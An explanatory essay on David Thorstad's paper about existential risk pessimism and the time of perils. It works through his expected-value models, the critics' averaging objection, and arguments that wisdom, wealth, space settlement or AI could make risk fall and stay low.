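# David Thorstad's "Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils" and the case for working on AI risk

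## Thorstad's argument and the models behind it

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other event that permanently and drastically reduces what humanity could become. Many philosophers who study these risks think that they are high, and that reducing them does far more good than almost any other use of the same money and effort. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues that the first view weakens the case for the second. If humanity runs a high risk of extinction in every century, it probably has a short future, and saving a short future is worth much less than saving a long one. Thorstad finds one good way to keep both views, which is to suppose that existential risk is high now but will drop to a low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. He doubts this hypothesis, which he calls the time of perils, after a phrase of the astronomer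 Carl Sagan.

### The two claims

The case for putting existential risk first owes much to the philosopher Derek Parfit, who in 1984 compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with a war that kills everyone. Parfit judged the second war many times worse because, besides killing the remaining 1%, it prevents all future generations from existing. If humanity's future could be very long, even a small cut in the chance of losing it seems to have enormous expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Longtermists think that the best things we can do now are best mainly because of their effects on the far future, and they often give reducing existential risk as their leading example.

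In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad (2023) uses the name "astronomical value thesis" for the claim that the best available ways of reducing existential risk today have astronomical value. He sets no figure for "astronomical", but he has in mind a comparison with work on poverty, inequality or global health. Defenders of the thesis hold that reducing existential risk is far more valuable than such work.

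The other claim is existential risk pessimism, the view that existential risk is very high. Thorstad uses 20% a century as an illustrative figure, which is in line with estimates from prominent pessimists. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by 2100. More recently, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of above 10% for the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade, in a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Hubinger also considers the current risks low, according to Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (2026).

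These estimates measure different things. Hubinger's covers one source of danger over one decade, so it would by itself put this century's risk above 10%, before adding pandemics or nuclear war. All the estimates are judgements, with no record of past extinctions to check them against. Thorstad's argument doesn't depend on their being right, and he thinks the true risk is much lower. For the sake of argument, he accepts the pessimist's 20% risk, ordinary expected-value reasoning, and the view that a world is better the more good lives it contains. He then asks how valuable it would be to reduce the risk.

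Thorstad has published several versions of the argument. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* came out in March 2022 as a working paper of the Global Priorities Institute, the Oxford research centre where he then held a fellowship. On 12 August 2022 he posted a version on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good with limited resources. He also retold the paper in a series on his blog, Reflective Altruism, which he marked as complete in *Blog update*. The revised paper, *High risk, low reward*, appeared as a working paper in 2023 and then in the journal *Philosophy and Public Affairs*.

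### The Simple Model

Everything else in the argument starts from a model by Ord. Thorstad's first version credited the model jointly to Ord and Tom Adamczewski, who had written a longer exposition of Ord's unpublished draft in 2017. Adamczewski replied in the forum comments that the model was entirely Ord's work.

The Simple Model makes three assumptions. Each century of human existence has the same value, v. Each century carries the same existential risk, r. And every existential catastrophe is an extinction, after which nothing of value happens. Humanity then collects the value of this century with probability 1−r, the value of the next with probability (1−r)², and so on without end. Writing W for the world as it stands, its expected value is

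V[W] = v(1−r) + v(1−r)² + v(1−r)³ + … = v(1−r)/r.

At a risk of 20% a century, the whole future of humanity is worth four times as much as one century, and at 0.1% it is worth 999 times as much.

Now suppose that some action X cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1−f)r, and leaves later risks alone. The chance of getting through this century rises by fr. Getting through it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1−r)/r for everything afterwards, which adds up to v/r. The value of the action is the product of the two:

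V[X] = fr × v/r = fv.

The r cancels, so the gain from halving the risk doesn't depend on how high the risk was. Halving a 20% risk makes survival ten percentage points more likely, and survival is worth 5v, so the gain is half of v. Halving a 2% risk makes survival only one point more likely, but survival is then worth 50v, so the gain is again half of v. In *Summary*, a digest of the paper for the Global Priorities Institute, Harris explains intuitively that there is not much future to save when risk is high, and that halving the risk removes very little of it when risk is low.

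So pessimism makes no difference here, which is surprising because people usually think a large danger is more worth fighting than a small one. The other result is worse for the astronomical value thesis. Since f cannot exceed 1, an action that reduces only this century's risk can be worth at most v, the value of a single century. Real actions achieve far less. Thorstad's example is an action that removes a trillionth of the risk, which is worth a trillionth of the value of a century. If ten billion people live in that century, this is about a hundredth of one life, and lifting several people out of poverty may well do more good.

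### Changing the assumptions

Thorstad then looks for a change to the model that would help the pessimist's case. One option is to measure cuts in percentage points rather than as a share of the risk, but this weakens the case further. It may be the fairer comparison, because going from 20% to 10% may be much harder than going from 2% to 1%. If f now stands for a fixed number of percentage points, the chance of survival rises by f, the prize is still v/r, and the gain is fv/r. Removing a tenth of a percentage point is then worth 0.005v when the risk is 20% and 0.5v when it is 0.2%, which is a hundred times more on the optimist's estimate of the risk.

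Neither measure includes cost. Thorstad's formulas give the value of reducing risk by a given amount, but someone deciding where to spend money also needs to know how much reduction the money buys. A large danger that few people have worked on might be cheap to reduce by a tenth. A pessimist could then have good reason to spend more on it, even though a one-tenth reduction is worth the same at any level of risk.

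A second change lets the value of a century grow over time, since future centuries may hold more people living longer and better lives. Under linear growth, where the tenth century is worth ten times the first, surviving this century is worth v/r² instead of v/r, and a relative cut is worth fv/r. Under quadratic growth, where the tenth century is worth a hundred times the first, the cut is worth fv(2−r)/r². At the pessimist's risk of 20%, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 0.5v with linear growth and 4.5v with quadratic growth. At the optimist's risk of 0.2%, the same reduction is worth 50v with linear growth and 49,950v with quadratic growth. Growth raises the value of the reduction much more for the optimist, because the most valuable centuries come late and a high risk makes it unlikely that anyone will reach them. An appendix to *High risk, low reward* also considers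 cubic growth, which might describe a civilisation settling space in all directions at once. The reduction is then worth 60.5v for the pessimist and about 75 million v for the optimist.

Exponential growth is an exception to this pattern. If value grows fast enough each century to outrun the risk, the sum has no limit, and at a 20% risk this takes growth of only 25% a century. Thorstad rejects indefinite exponential growth as unrealistic, since today's income per person, growing at 2.1% a year, would pass 10^100 dollars within 110 centuries. That seems right about endless growth, but it does not apply to a future in which value rises steeply for a while and then levels off. If every century after this one were worth K times as much as this one, the same derivation would give a gain of fv[r + K(1−r)]. With K at 1,000, cutting the risk by a tenth would be worth 80v at a risk of 20% and 98v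 at a risk of 2%. Pessimism would reduce the gain rather little, and the size of the gain would depend almost wholly on K. Thorstad's results for growth therefore assume that it comes slowly compared with the risk. He accepts that timing matters, and says that space settlement would have to begin soon to help much.

The third change extends the effect of an action beyond this century. Removing all risk for the next ten centuries would be worth only ten centuries, so the effect has to last much longer to matter. Thorstad generously considers an action that cuts the risk by a fraction f in every century for ever. Its value is

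[f/(1−f)] × (v/r).

A permanent cut of a tenth lowers the risk from 20% to 18% a century and raises the value of the future from 4v to about 4.56v, a gain of five-ninths of v. Even a permanent cut of nine-tenths adds only 45v. The gain goes to infinity as f, the fraction of risk removed, approaches 1, but Thorstad knows of no proposal that would permanently eliminate existential risk. And r is again in the denominator, so the gain shrinks as pessimism grows.

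### The time of perils model

In all these models except the ones with very fast growth, the pessimist's trouble is that 20% a century goes on for ever. The last change drops that assumption. Let N be the number of centuries for which risk stays at its high level r, which Thorstad calls the perilous period, and let r_l be the much lower risk per century afterwards, the post-peril risk. A world that has come through the perilous period is worth

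V_SAFE = v(1−r_l)/r_l,

which is the Simple Model with the lower risk put in: 99v if the post-peril risk is 1%, and 999v if it is 0.1%. Humanity reaches that world with probability (1−r)^N. An action that cuts this century's risk by the fraction f is now worth

V[X] = fv[1 − (1−r)^N] + fr(1−r)^(N−1) V_SAFE.

Both terms start, as before, from the increase of fr in the chance of surviving this century. The first term is the value of that increase within the perilous period. Surviving this century gives humanity v for certain, another v with probability 1−r, and so on for N centuries, and multiplying this sum by fr gives the first term. The bracket is the probability that humanity dies out before the period ends, so the term can never exceed fv. The second term is the value of that increase for the safe future. It multiplies fr by the probability of surviving the other N−1 perilous centuries,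 and then by the value of the world after them. Thorstad calls the second term the crucial factor. If the action has astronomical value, nearly all of that value has to come from this term.

The size of the crucial factor depends heavily on N and r_l. These are some of Thorstad's values for a cut of a tenth in this century's risk, with r at 20%:

| Post-peril risk per century | N = 2 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
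|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16.0v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160.0v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

(The penultimate draft's prose gives 160 centuries for N = 2 and a post-peril risk of 0.1%, but the table and the formula both give 16.) Down each column, every tenfold fall in post-peril risk multiplies the value by about ten, as long as the perilous period is short. The value falls sharply from left to right as the perilous period gets longer. With 50 perilous centuries, post-peril risk hardly affects the value, because at 20% risk a century there is almost no chance of reaching the safer period.

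Thorstad compares humanity to a person facing a daily risk of death. If the person had a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend, and would likely have a long and happy life after surviving it, it would make sense to spend a great deal on improving the odds. If the same daily risk lasted a year, the chance of survival would be about 4 in 10^36, and the person would do better to make the remaining days pleasant. A long time of perils puts humanity in the second position, so the pessimist's case for reducing existential risk requires a short one.

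The pessimist also needs a low post-peril risk. Once that risk approaches 1%, Thorstad writes, it becomes hard to see how further changes to the model could produce a very high value. This looks too strong, because the table holds the value of a century constant, and growth adds much more value when the future is long. Adding his linear growth to the time of perils model raises the table's 16v to about 16,000v, and adding his quadratic growth raises even the 1.6v for a post-peril risk of 1% to about 32,000v. Quadratic growth is a generous assumption, as Thorstad says. Still, a fall in risk and a rise in value multiply each other, so a pessimist who expects both needs a smaller fall in risk than the table suggests.

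### When pessimism raises the value

In *High Risk, Low Reward*, a short guest post for an Oxford ethics blog, Thorstad says that pessimism at best has no bearing on the astronomical value thesis and in most cases counts against it. Under his own time of perils formula, however, a more pessimistic estimate makes a relative cut in risk worth more as long as the risk per century, r, is below 1/N, where N is the number of perilous centuries. A higher r has two opposite effects on the crucial factor, r(1−r)^(N−1). It raises the factor by making a relative cut larger in percentage points, and lowers it by making the remaining N−1 perilous centuries harder to survive. The derivative of the factor with respect to r is (1−r)^(N−2) × (1−Nr), which is positive when r is below 1/N, so the factor rises with r in that range. The first term of the formula rises with r throughout, so the value of the cut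 rises too.

If the perilous period lasts two centuries, the threshold is 50%, well above most pessimists' estimates of the risk. With a post-peril risk of 0.1%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 2.0v if the risk is 2% and 16.0v if it is 20%. If the period lasts twenty centuries, the threshold is only 5%, and Thorstad's warning applies. The same cut is then worth 1.9v if the risk is 5% and 0.4v if it is 20%.

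The case of a single perilous century is the simplest. With N = 1 the two terms add up to

V[X] = frv/r_l,

and the value rises in direct proportion to r. Someone who thinks this century ten times as dangerous as a neighbour does, while agreeing about what follows, should value the same relative cut ten times as much. That is the ordinary intuition about large dangers, restored in full. It holds for relative cuts only. A cut of a fixed number of percentage points is worth the same at every level of r when N = 1, and it loses value as r rises when the perilous period is longer.

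Pessimism weakens the case for reducing risk in the constant-risk models because r represents both the risk this century and the risk in every later century. Thorstad defines pessimism as a view about this century in *High risk, low reward*, but as a view about per-century risk in general in the blog post. The estimates he cites to support it only cover the period up to 2100. Ord, for example, puts the risk this century at one in six but gives humanity about even odds of never suffering an existential catastrophe, which would be impossible if the same risk recurred every century. He is pessimistic about this century and optimistic about later ones, and the models don't undermine that combination if the optimism is justified.

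## Whether existential risk will soon fall and stay low

Ord's combination of views is justified only if existential risk falls within a few centuries to about 0.1% a century or less, and then stays there. People have given four main reasons to expect this: humanity will grow wiser, grow richer, spread into space, or build AI that can keep it safe. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad rejects the arguments from wisdom, wealth and space, and leaves the argument from AI open.

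### Wisdom, wealth and space

Sagan thought that humanity was in danger because its power had grown faster than its wisdom. Ord hopes that humanity as a whole will acquire virtues such as patience and unity, even if individual people change little. Thorstad replies that neither of them explains why humanity should become wiser soon, or how that would reduce risk so much. To illustrate with unity, he considers a country with at least 5% of the world's people, such as China or India. If it came to care about everyone instead of only its own citizens, it would have at most twenty times as many people to protect, and so at most twenty times as much reason to reduce existential risk. A fall in risk from 20% to 0.1% is two-hundredfold. However, Thorstad's limit applies to how much a country cares, and risk need not fall in the same proportion. A united world would also have no arms races. Ord has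 since described the institutions he has in mind in a contribution to the UN's Human Development Report. According to van der Merwe and Stafforini's summary in their newsletter *Future Matters*, he calls for international bodies with outstanding forecasters, a strong ability to coordinate and wide support. He describes what safety would require, but that is not much reason to expect it within a century or two.

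The argument from wealth is more exact. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020) models an economy with a consumer goods sector and a safety sector. Existential risk rises with consumer output and falls with safety output. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so they move workers and research into safety. Risk climbs for a while and then falls towards zero.

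Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but he has two objections. The first is that most of the risk that worries pessimists comes from technologies such as AI and engineered pathogens, not from consumption, and safety research can itself be dangerous. For example, a technique for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also send them towards it. The second is that the model assumes society spends the best possible amount on safety, while in practice each country would rather let others pay. In the forum discussion, Thorstad adds that Aschenbrenner's result is conditional on safety research lowering risk fast enough, which Aschenbrenner doesn't show. In 2024, Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell wrote a later version that lets risk depend on technology, which largely answers the first objection. The second still stands, because bad enough policy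 can undo the result.

Space settlement would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the risk from all natural causes this century at one in ten thousand, a tiny part of his estimate of total existential risk. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could resist an AI that controlled Earth, and he thinks people able to infect everyone on Earth would probably be able to reach Mars too. Colonies around distant stars would be safer, but humanity won't have them for millennia.

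A forum commenter replied that Mars would have advance warning, airlocks and close control of its environment, and that the number of colonies could double every century. Thorstad answered that twenty doublings would produce more than a million settlements, while the nearest star is over four light years away. The commenter thought about ten colonies, some perhaps on asteroids or in orbit, would be enough to survive any catastrophe not deliberately aimed at all of them. Matthew Rendall, who later criticized Thorstad more broadly in *Extinction risk and longtermism*, argued similarly in *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024) that many settlements may remain vulnerable, but extinction requires all of them to fail. This is a fair reply about plagues and wars, but the commenter conceded that it does little about a hostile AI.

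### How AI could make the world safe

Thorstad sets AI aside in a footnote to the paper, saying it raises too many conceptual and empirical questions to settle there. In the forum post, he says that if the other arguments fail, it becomes more important to know whether superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would end the time of perils.

The researcher Carl Shulman thinks it quite likely that existential risk will approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. He argued this briefly in a comment of 2 September 2022 on the post *The discount rate is not zero*. *Time of perils*, the EA Forum's reference page on the hypothesis, quotes the comment as the argument that the period of high risk will be short.

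Several of his mechanisms are defences against particular dangers. Cheap and widespread detection, physical barriers and sterilisation could stop a pathogen before it spread. Advanced technology could protect neutral countries from a nuclear winter. Production could recover after a disaster if communities could make most of what they need locally. Colonies in space would survive a disaster on Earth. None of these defences requires a superintelligence, although AI could bring them sooner by doing much of the research.

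The other mechanisms use AI for protection. AI systems that do what people intend could block the ones that don't. They could also enforce a ban on wars with weapons of mass destruction, and Shulman thinks they could do so for billions of years because the same system can keep running. He expects the world to keep changing until it reaches a stable arrangement and then to stay there.

No human institution has lasted more than a few thousand years, but Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman argue in *Artificial general intelligence and lock-in* (2022) that institutions run by AI could last far longer. Human institutions drift because their members die and their successors interpret the founding rules differently. An AI with human-level abilities need not die, and its operators can copy it exactly. An institution run by such AIs could store many copies of its founding goals and of the AIs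 that first interpreted them, and compare the copies regularly to repair any that had changed. If a case came up that the founders had not foreseen, the institution could restart an original copy of the AI and ask it. They conclude, in van der Merwe and Stafforini's summary, that such institutions could survive for millions or even trillions of years if a significant fraction of the world's powers agree to set them up and enable them to defend themselves.

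Redundancy makes these long periods conceivable. If an institution keeps ten copies of its goals, and each has an independent 1% chance of being corrupted between one check and the next, the chance of losing all ten in that interval is 1 in 10^20. A commenter on Thorstad's post used the same reasoning to dispute his assumption that risk stays fixed after the time of perils. In computing, the commenter argued, each extra unit of resources can roughly halve the chance of an error, so a civilisation that tried hard to survive could keep reducing its risk. This reasoning requires failures to be independent, but copies of one AI share its flaws, and an argument or attack that corrupts one may corrupt them all.

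Holden Karnofsky, who relies on lock-in, has also criticized his own case for it. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he called his earlier treatment hand-wavy and noted that he had only informal notes by Riedel to support it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman filled much of that gap, but they defend only the claim that lock-in is feasible. Whether the great powers would agree to build such an institution, and whether it would be a good one, are political questions. A permanent tyranny could protect its subjects from extinction and still be an existential catastrophe, because it would destroy most of humanity's potential. Thorstad models every existential catastrophe as extinction, so his models would assign this tyranny the full value of a safe world. A defender of the time of perils has to argue for a kind of stability that also leaves the future worth having.

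### A risk that humanity runs once

The models assume that humanity faces some level of risk in every century. That assumption suits a state risk, which lasts as long as some condition does, such as the existence of large nuclear arsenals. A transition risk instead arises once, when humanity passes from one condition to another. One of Thorstad's forum commenters argued that AI is a transition risk. On this view, people will at some point create a superhuman AI, and either it will wipe them out or it won't. If it doesn't, any later hostile AI would have to contend with the first one, which could match it and would have a head start.

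Suppose that superintelligence has a 40% chance of arriving in any given century until it does, that its arrival carries a 50% chance of extinction, and that nothing else threatens humanity. This century's risk is then 20%, the same as the pessimist's figure. If humanity survives this century, superintelligence may already have arrived, so the risk in the next century is only 15%. It falls to about 11% in the third century and 0.4% in the tenth. Humanity has a 50% chance of never going extinct, compared with zero in the Simple Model, which starts with the same 20% risk.

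So a pessimist about AI can expect risk to fall without supposing that humanity will become wiser or that any lasting danger will shrink. But it is hard to show that AI is a transition risk. Nuclear weapons also arrived once, and the danger has lasted as long as the weapons. The danger from AI would also last if developers had to solve safety again for each new generation of systems, or if dangerous systems became cheap enough for small groups to build. The commenter's answer relies on the friendly AI's head start, which helps most where defending is about as easy as attacking. It helps less against a pathogen that an attacker needs to release only once.

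### Thorstad's doubts about a singularity

Thorstad responded to the AI route in an October 2025 interview, Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*. He says that anyone who claims AI has the power to remove all other risks has to explain where that power comes from, and that in the popular version of the argument it comes from a singularity.

Thorstad had already argued against that idea in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He defines the hypothesis strictly, as the claim that self-improving AI systems will grow in intelligence at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad thinks claims like this start with a low probability and need excellent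 evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect slower growth.

Good ideas get harder to find. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s. Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years (Moore's law) only by adding researchers, whose productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Bottlenecks also slow growth. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole process runs only ten times faster. Power supplies, factories and the size of atoms set physical limits.

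Thorstad's last reason is that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains on tasks such as chess, Go and weather prediction. This is weaker than it looks, because a linear gain can be large if the scale is logarithmic. In chess, every 400 rating points multiply a player's expected odds by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds.

The point about ideas is the most serious, and economists have a standard way to model it. Let A be the level of AI software and S the amount of research effort, with

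dA/dt = S^λ × A^(1−β).

A larger β means progress gets harder more quickly as A rises, and λ measures how much extra effort adds. If AIs do all the research, and their effective number grows in proportion to A, then S can be replaced by A, and the growth rate of A is A^(λ−β). Growth speeds up if λ/β is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Progress can therefore accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, if the AI workforce grows fast enough to compensate. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend this kind of model to many linked sectors. They find that automating research both offsets diminishing returns and increases how much each field benefits from research in others.

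Tom Davidson and a co-author reply more directly to Thorstad and other sceptics in *Rebooting the singularity*. One estimate of λ/β that they use has a 90% interval from 0.82 to 2.42, as corrected in the forum discussion of the paper, so it is compatible with either outcome. A commenter there also questioned whether AI researchers would multiply in the way the model assumes, because a thousand copies of one researcher share the same blind spots and lack the varied training and ideas of a thousand people. The co-author answered that copies could retrain and specialise, and that every copy is as good as the original, whereas a company hiring a thousand people has to settle for progressively worse candidates.

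The same paper separates the strong singularity hypothesis from a weaker one, which it describes as better supported and nearly as worrying for AI safety. In the interview, Thorstad dismisses the weak singularity as a retreat to a different claim that needs its own discussion. It is a different claim, but the time of perils hypothesis may require nothing stronger. That hypothesis is framed in centuries, so AI that took fifty years to overtake human researchers, and never became a thousand times more intelligent than they are, would still arrive within the model's first century. Most of the defences on Shulman's list require plentiful research and cheap production, and lock-in requires AI of roughly human ability that operators can copy.

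If Thorstad's doubts are correct, AI is also less dangerous. He argues in the same paper that if AI improves slowly, people have time to react and rival projects have time to compete, so it is harder for one system to seize control of the world. A pessimist who fears extinction from AI already assumes that it will be enormously powerful, and can fairly ask why a well-intentioned AI could not use that power to protect people. However, an AI would have to keep succeeding for thousands of centuries to protect humanity, while a single success would be enough to destroy it.

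### AI that does AI research

In January 2026, Davidson and colleagues wrote that AI labs were increasingly using AI to speed up AI research, a feedback loop that might eventually produce the runaway growth that Thorstad doubts. The speedup depends on how much of the work people still have to do.

In Thorstad's arithmetic about bottlenecks, if AI completely took over a quarter of the labour and the staff spread themselves over the rest, the same work would go about 1.33 times as fast. At 90% it would go ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. Most of the acceleration comes when AI takes over the last tasks that people still do, which are probably the hardest to automate. AI could therefore do a large share of the work without making it much faster overall.

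The labs' use of AI makes it harder to believe that AI is centuries away from doing most AI research. For a pessimist whose main worry is AI, this is some evidence that the critical period will come soon and that the perilous period could last only a century or two. The labs' use of AI doesn't test Thorstad's claim that growth will slow before AI is orders of magnitude beyond humans.

### Why speed doesn't show safety

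Fast AI research brings forward new technologies, including weapons as well as defences, so it may not make risk low after the time of perils. Thorstad observes that pessimists think risk is high now because humanity has invented powerful technologies, and future technologies will be more powerful still. By that reasoning, risk should rise. Anyone who expects it to fall must believe that defences will win in the end, or that some institution will control dangerous technologies without itself going wrong, and the speed of AI progress is little evidence for either.

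It could even count against them. If AI compresses a century of inventions into a decade, people will have less time to test each one and agree on rules for it. If each generation of AI helps build the next, humanity may face a series of transitions, and the methods that kept one generation safe may not work on its successor.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlines a version of the time of perils hypothesis in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He opens with a scene from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask an alien civilisation how it survived its technological adolescence without destroying itself. He describes powerful AI as a rite of passage for humanity and expects a far better world afterwards, but he doesn't estimate how dangerous each century in that world would be.

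The value of reducing risk depends on the estimate of post-peril risk. If one perilous century carries a 20% risk, cutting that risk by a tenth is worth 2v when the post-peril risk is 1% a century, and 200v when it is 0.01%. Shulman's defences and AI-run institutions give some reason to hope for the lower figure, but fast progress in AI research is equally compatible with both.

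## How probable a lasting fall in risk has to be

Someone who can't tell whether risk will fall to 0.01% a century or stay at 20% can calculate expected value across both possibilities. An improbable scenario can account for most of that value if it contains a vast future. Several of Thorstad's critics therefore argue that the time of perils hypothesis can justify work on existential risk even if it is unlikely to be true. How unlikely the hypothesis can be depends on how safe the later world would be.

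### The averaging objection

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell recommends that people who are unsure about existential risk spread their credence over several models instead of relying on the best one. He estimates this century's risk at about 1%, and thinks the most likely future is one in which risk is always too low to matter. But he also gives some weight to a time of perils, and thinks this is enough to give current work a very high expected value. In a later post, "Rule high stakes in, not out", which Thorstad quotes in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025), Chappell argues that if a model with extremely high stakes deserves even 1% credence, the stakes are high in expectation, whatever the other 99% implies. He allows one exception, where a rival scenario is extreme enough in the opposite direction to cancel the first.

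Shulman makes a similar point about life expectancy. He thinks humanity has a better than even chance of reaching a safe and stable state. If he is right, its expected lifespan is at least about half of what it would be if safety were certain, which is a small loss on a logarithmic scale. He writes that denying that the future is very long in expectation requires "99%+++ credence" that humanity will never reach such a state. He made this remark in the same comment as his list of defences, in reply to another writer, not Thorstad.

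Shulman also cites the climate economist Martin Weitzman, who showed that when the right discount rate is uncertain, the lowest plausible rate dominates over long periods. The same holds for extinction risk. If the risk per century is constant but unknown, and equally likely to be 20% or 0.01%, the average is about 10%. But humanity's chance of surviving a thousand centuries is 45%, the same as under a known risk of 0.08% per century. The possibility that the risk is 20% roughly halves humanity's chance of survival early on and hardly changes it after that.

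The blogger Bentham's Bulldog applies the objection to much larger numbers in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025), a reply to another of Thorstad's papers. Suppose there is a 10% chance that near-zero risk is achievable, and a 10% chance that humanity, if saved from one catastrophe, would survive long enough to achieve it. Together these chances divide the value of preventing the catastrophe by a hundred. But if there is a 0.01% chance that the future could hold 10^52 happy people, a cut in risk of one part in 10^20 still saves 10^26 lives in expectation. The blogger argues that avoiding this result requires the probability of a large future to shrink in proportion to its size, and that it is hard to be certain that it does.

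### What a small credence is worth

Thorstad's formula can put numbers on the objection. Suppose a person gives some credence to a time of perils that lasts two centuries, and otherwise expects a 20% risk in every century for ever. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.1v if risk never falls, so the expected value is an average of 0.1v and the time of perils value, weighted by credence. These figures are not Thorstad's own, but they follow from his formula:

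| Post-peril risk per century | 10% credence | 1% credence | 0.001% credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.7v | 0.3v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 16.1v | 1.7v | 0.1v |
| 0.00001% | 16,000v | 1,600v | 1.7v |

With a post-peril risk of 0.01%, Chappell's 1% credence makes the cut worth 1.7 centuries of value, seventeen times what it would be worth if risk never fell. That is a large increase, but the total is hardly astronomical. At a credence of one in 100,000, the time of perils adds almost nothing. In the bottom row, where humanity would last a billion years on average, a 1% credence makes the cut worth 1,600v. The action in Thorstad's example, which removes a trillionth of the risk, was worth about a hundredth of a life in the Simple Model. With 1% credence, it is worth about a sixth of a life in the middle row and 160 lives in the bottom row.

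Whether a credence in a lasting fall in risk is too small to matter depends on how low the risk would fall, because the value of the cut depends roughly on the credence divided by the post-peril risk. A credence a thousand times smaller gives the same value if the post-peril risk is also a thousand times smaller. The effect is stronger if the value of a century grows over time. With linear growth, a credence of one in 100,000 in a post-peril risk of 0.01% makes the cut worth about 16.5v, compared with 0.5v if risk never falls.

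In the forum discussion of his 2022 post, Thorstad agreed that a one-in-a-million chance of a strong enough version of the time of perils hypothesis would, on many assumptions, make reducing risk astronomically valuable. By a strong version he meant a short perilous period followed by very low risk.

### High now and low later

Uncertainty about how high the risk is doesn't by itself help the pessimist. The person who thinks risk is equally likely to be 20% in every century or 0.01% in every century should value the future at about 5,000v, nearly all of it from the safer possibility. Yet cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.1v at either level, as in the Simple Model, and so 0.1v on average. A cut of a fixed number of percentage points can be worth more on average, but still at most v, because no action can remove more risk than there is.

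The objection therefore depends on worlds in which risk is high now and low later. One forum commenter warned against combining the large reduction in risk from worlds that are always dangerous with the long future from worlds that are always safe. Weitzman's result doesn't solve this problem, because averaging over permanent levels of risk lengthens the expected future without making a relative cut in risk more valuable. Shulman's argument does involve the required fall in risk if risk is high today, because his safe state comes later.

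A forum post, *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, objects to the averaging on other grounds. The measurable effects of health and development programmes fade within years or decades, and the post's author expects the effects of reducing near-term extinction risk to fade too, leaving the chance of an astronomically valuable future almost unchanged. The comparison is doubtful because extinction, unlike a lapse in a health programme, can't be reversed. Preventing extinction has little lasting effect only if humanity would probably die out soon anyway, which is the point in dispute.

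### Whether a fall would be surprising

Thorstad thinks the time of perils hypothesis starts with a very low probability. In the 2022 discussion, he pointed out that it requires existential risk to have risen recently, to be rising still, and soon to drop to almost nothing and stay there forever. Few quantities in nature behave like that. He suggested that, without an argument for the drop, most people would give the hypothesis less than one chance in a million.

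A commenter replied that once a person accepts that risk is high today, the alternatives to a later fall are surprising too. Risk can't always have been this high, because modern humans have existed for about 3,000 centuries, and at 20% risk per century their chance of surviving that long would have been about 1 in 10^291. Risk must therefore have been low and then risen, and it will now either stay high or fall. The commenter saw no strong reason to expect it to stay high, and wanted one before giving a fall less than a 10% chance. Dangers to individuals suggest that a fall is normal. Someone who catches a serious infection or comes under fire usually either dies or returns to safety, and hardly anyone repeatedly faces a one-in-four chance of death for long.

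Another commenter answered that a fall is not enough, because the perilous period must also be short and the later risk very low. They added that risk might drift or oscillate instead, and that if large changes are rare, the present level will probably persist. The first commenter conceded that they had overlooked oscillation, and thought that prior considerations might justify 90% to 99.9% confidence that the hypothesis is false. They also admitted that dangers rarely fall far below their starting level, but the largest values in the table require a risk that is probably much lower than any humanity has faced.

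The first commenter also asked what a person frozen today should expect on waking in the 41st century. Survival until then would be strong evidence of safety. Someone who began with 1% credence in a two-century time of perils followed by a risk of 0.01% per century, and 99% credence in a constant risk of 20% per century, should raise the 1% to 36% after twenty centuries of survival and to 98% after forty. But the person who wakes already knows that humanity survived, while someone deciding today has to count the futures in which it doesn't, which Thorstad's formula already includes. The thought experiment gives a reason to think that humanity will be safe if it lasts, but not that it will last.

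### Thorstad's reply

Thorstad calls the averaging objection the "nontrivial probability gambit" and complains that his critics give the hypothesis a modest probability without offering new evidence for it. He argues that the versions that yield very high values combine several strong claims: risk is 10–20% this century, it will fall by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000 within a few centuries, and it will then stay low, without exception, for a million or a billion years. He finds it far from obvious that this combination deserves a probability near 1%, though he doesn't commit to one near 10^-5 or 10^-15.

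A pessimist already accepts the first claim, and Thorstad grants it for the sake of argument, so it shouldn't lower the probability in this dispute. The other claims are not independent, since an institution able to cut risk ten-thousandfold might also be able to keep it low. The requirement that risk stay low without exception is harder to meet. In 2022 Thorstad suggested that risk might fall but occasionally flare up again. If the post-peril risk is 0.01% except for one century in every hundred, when it returns to 20%, the value of the safe world falls from 9,999v to about 480v. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 8v instead of 160v, even to someone certain of the other claims.

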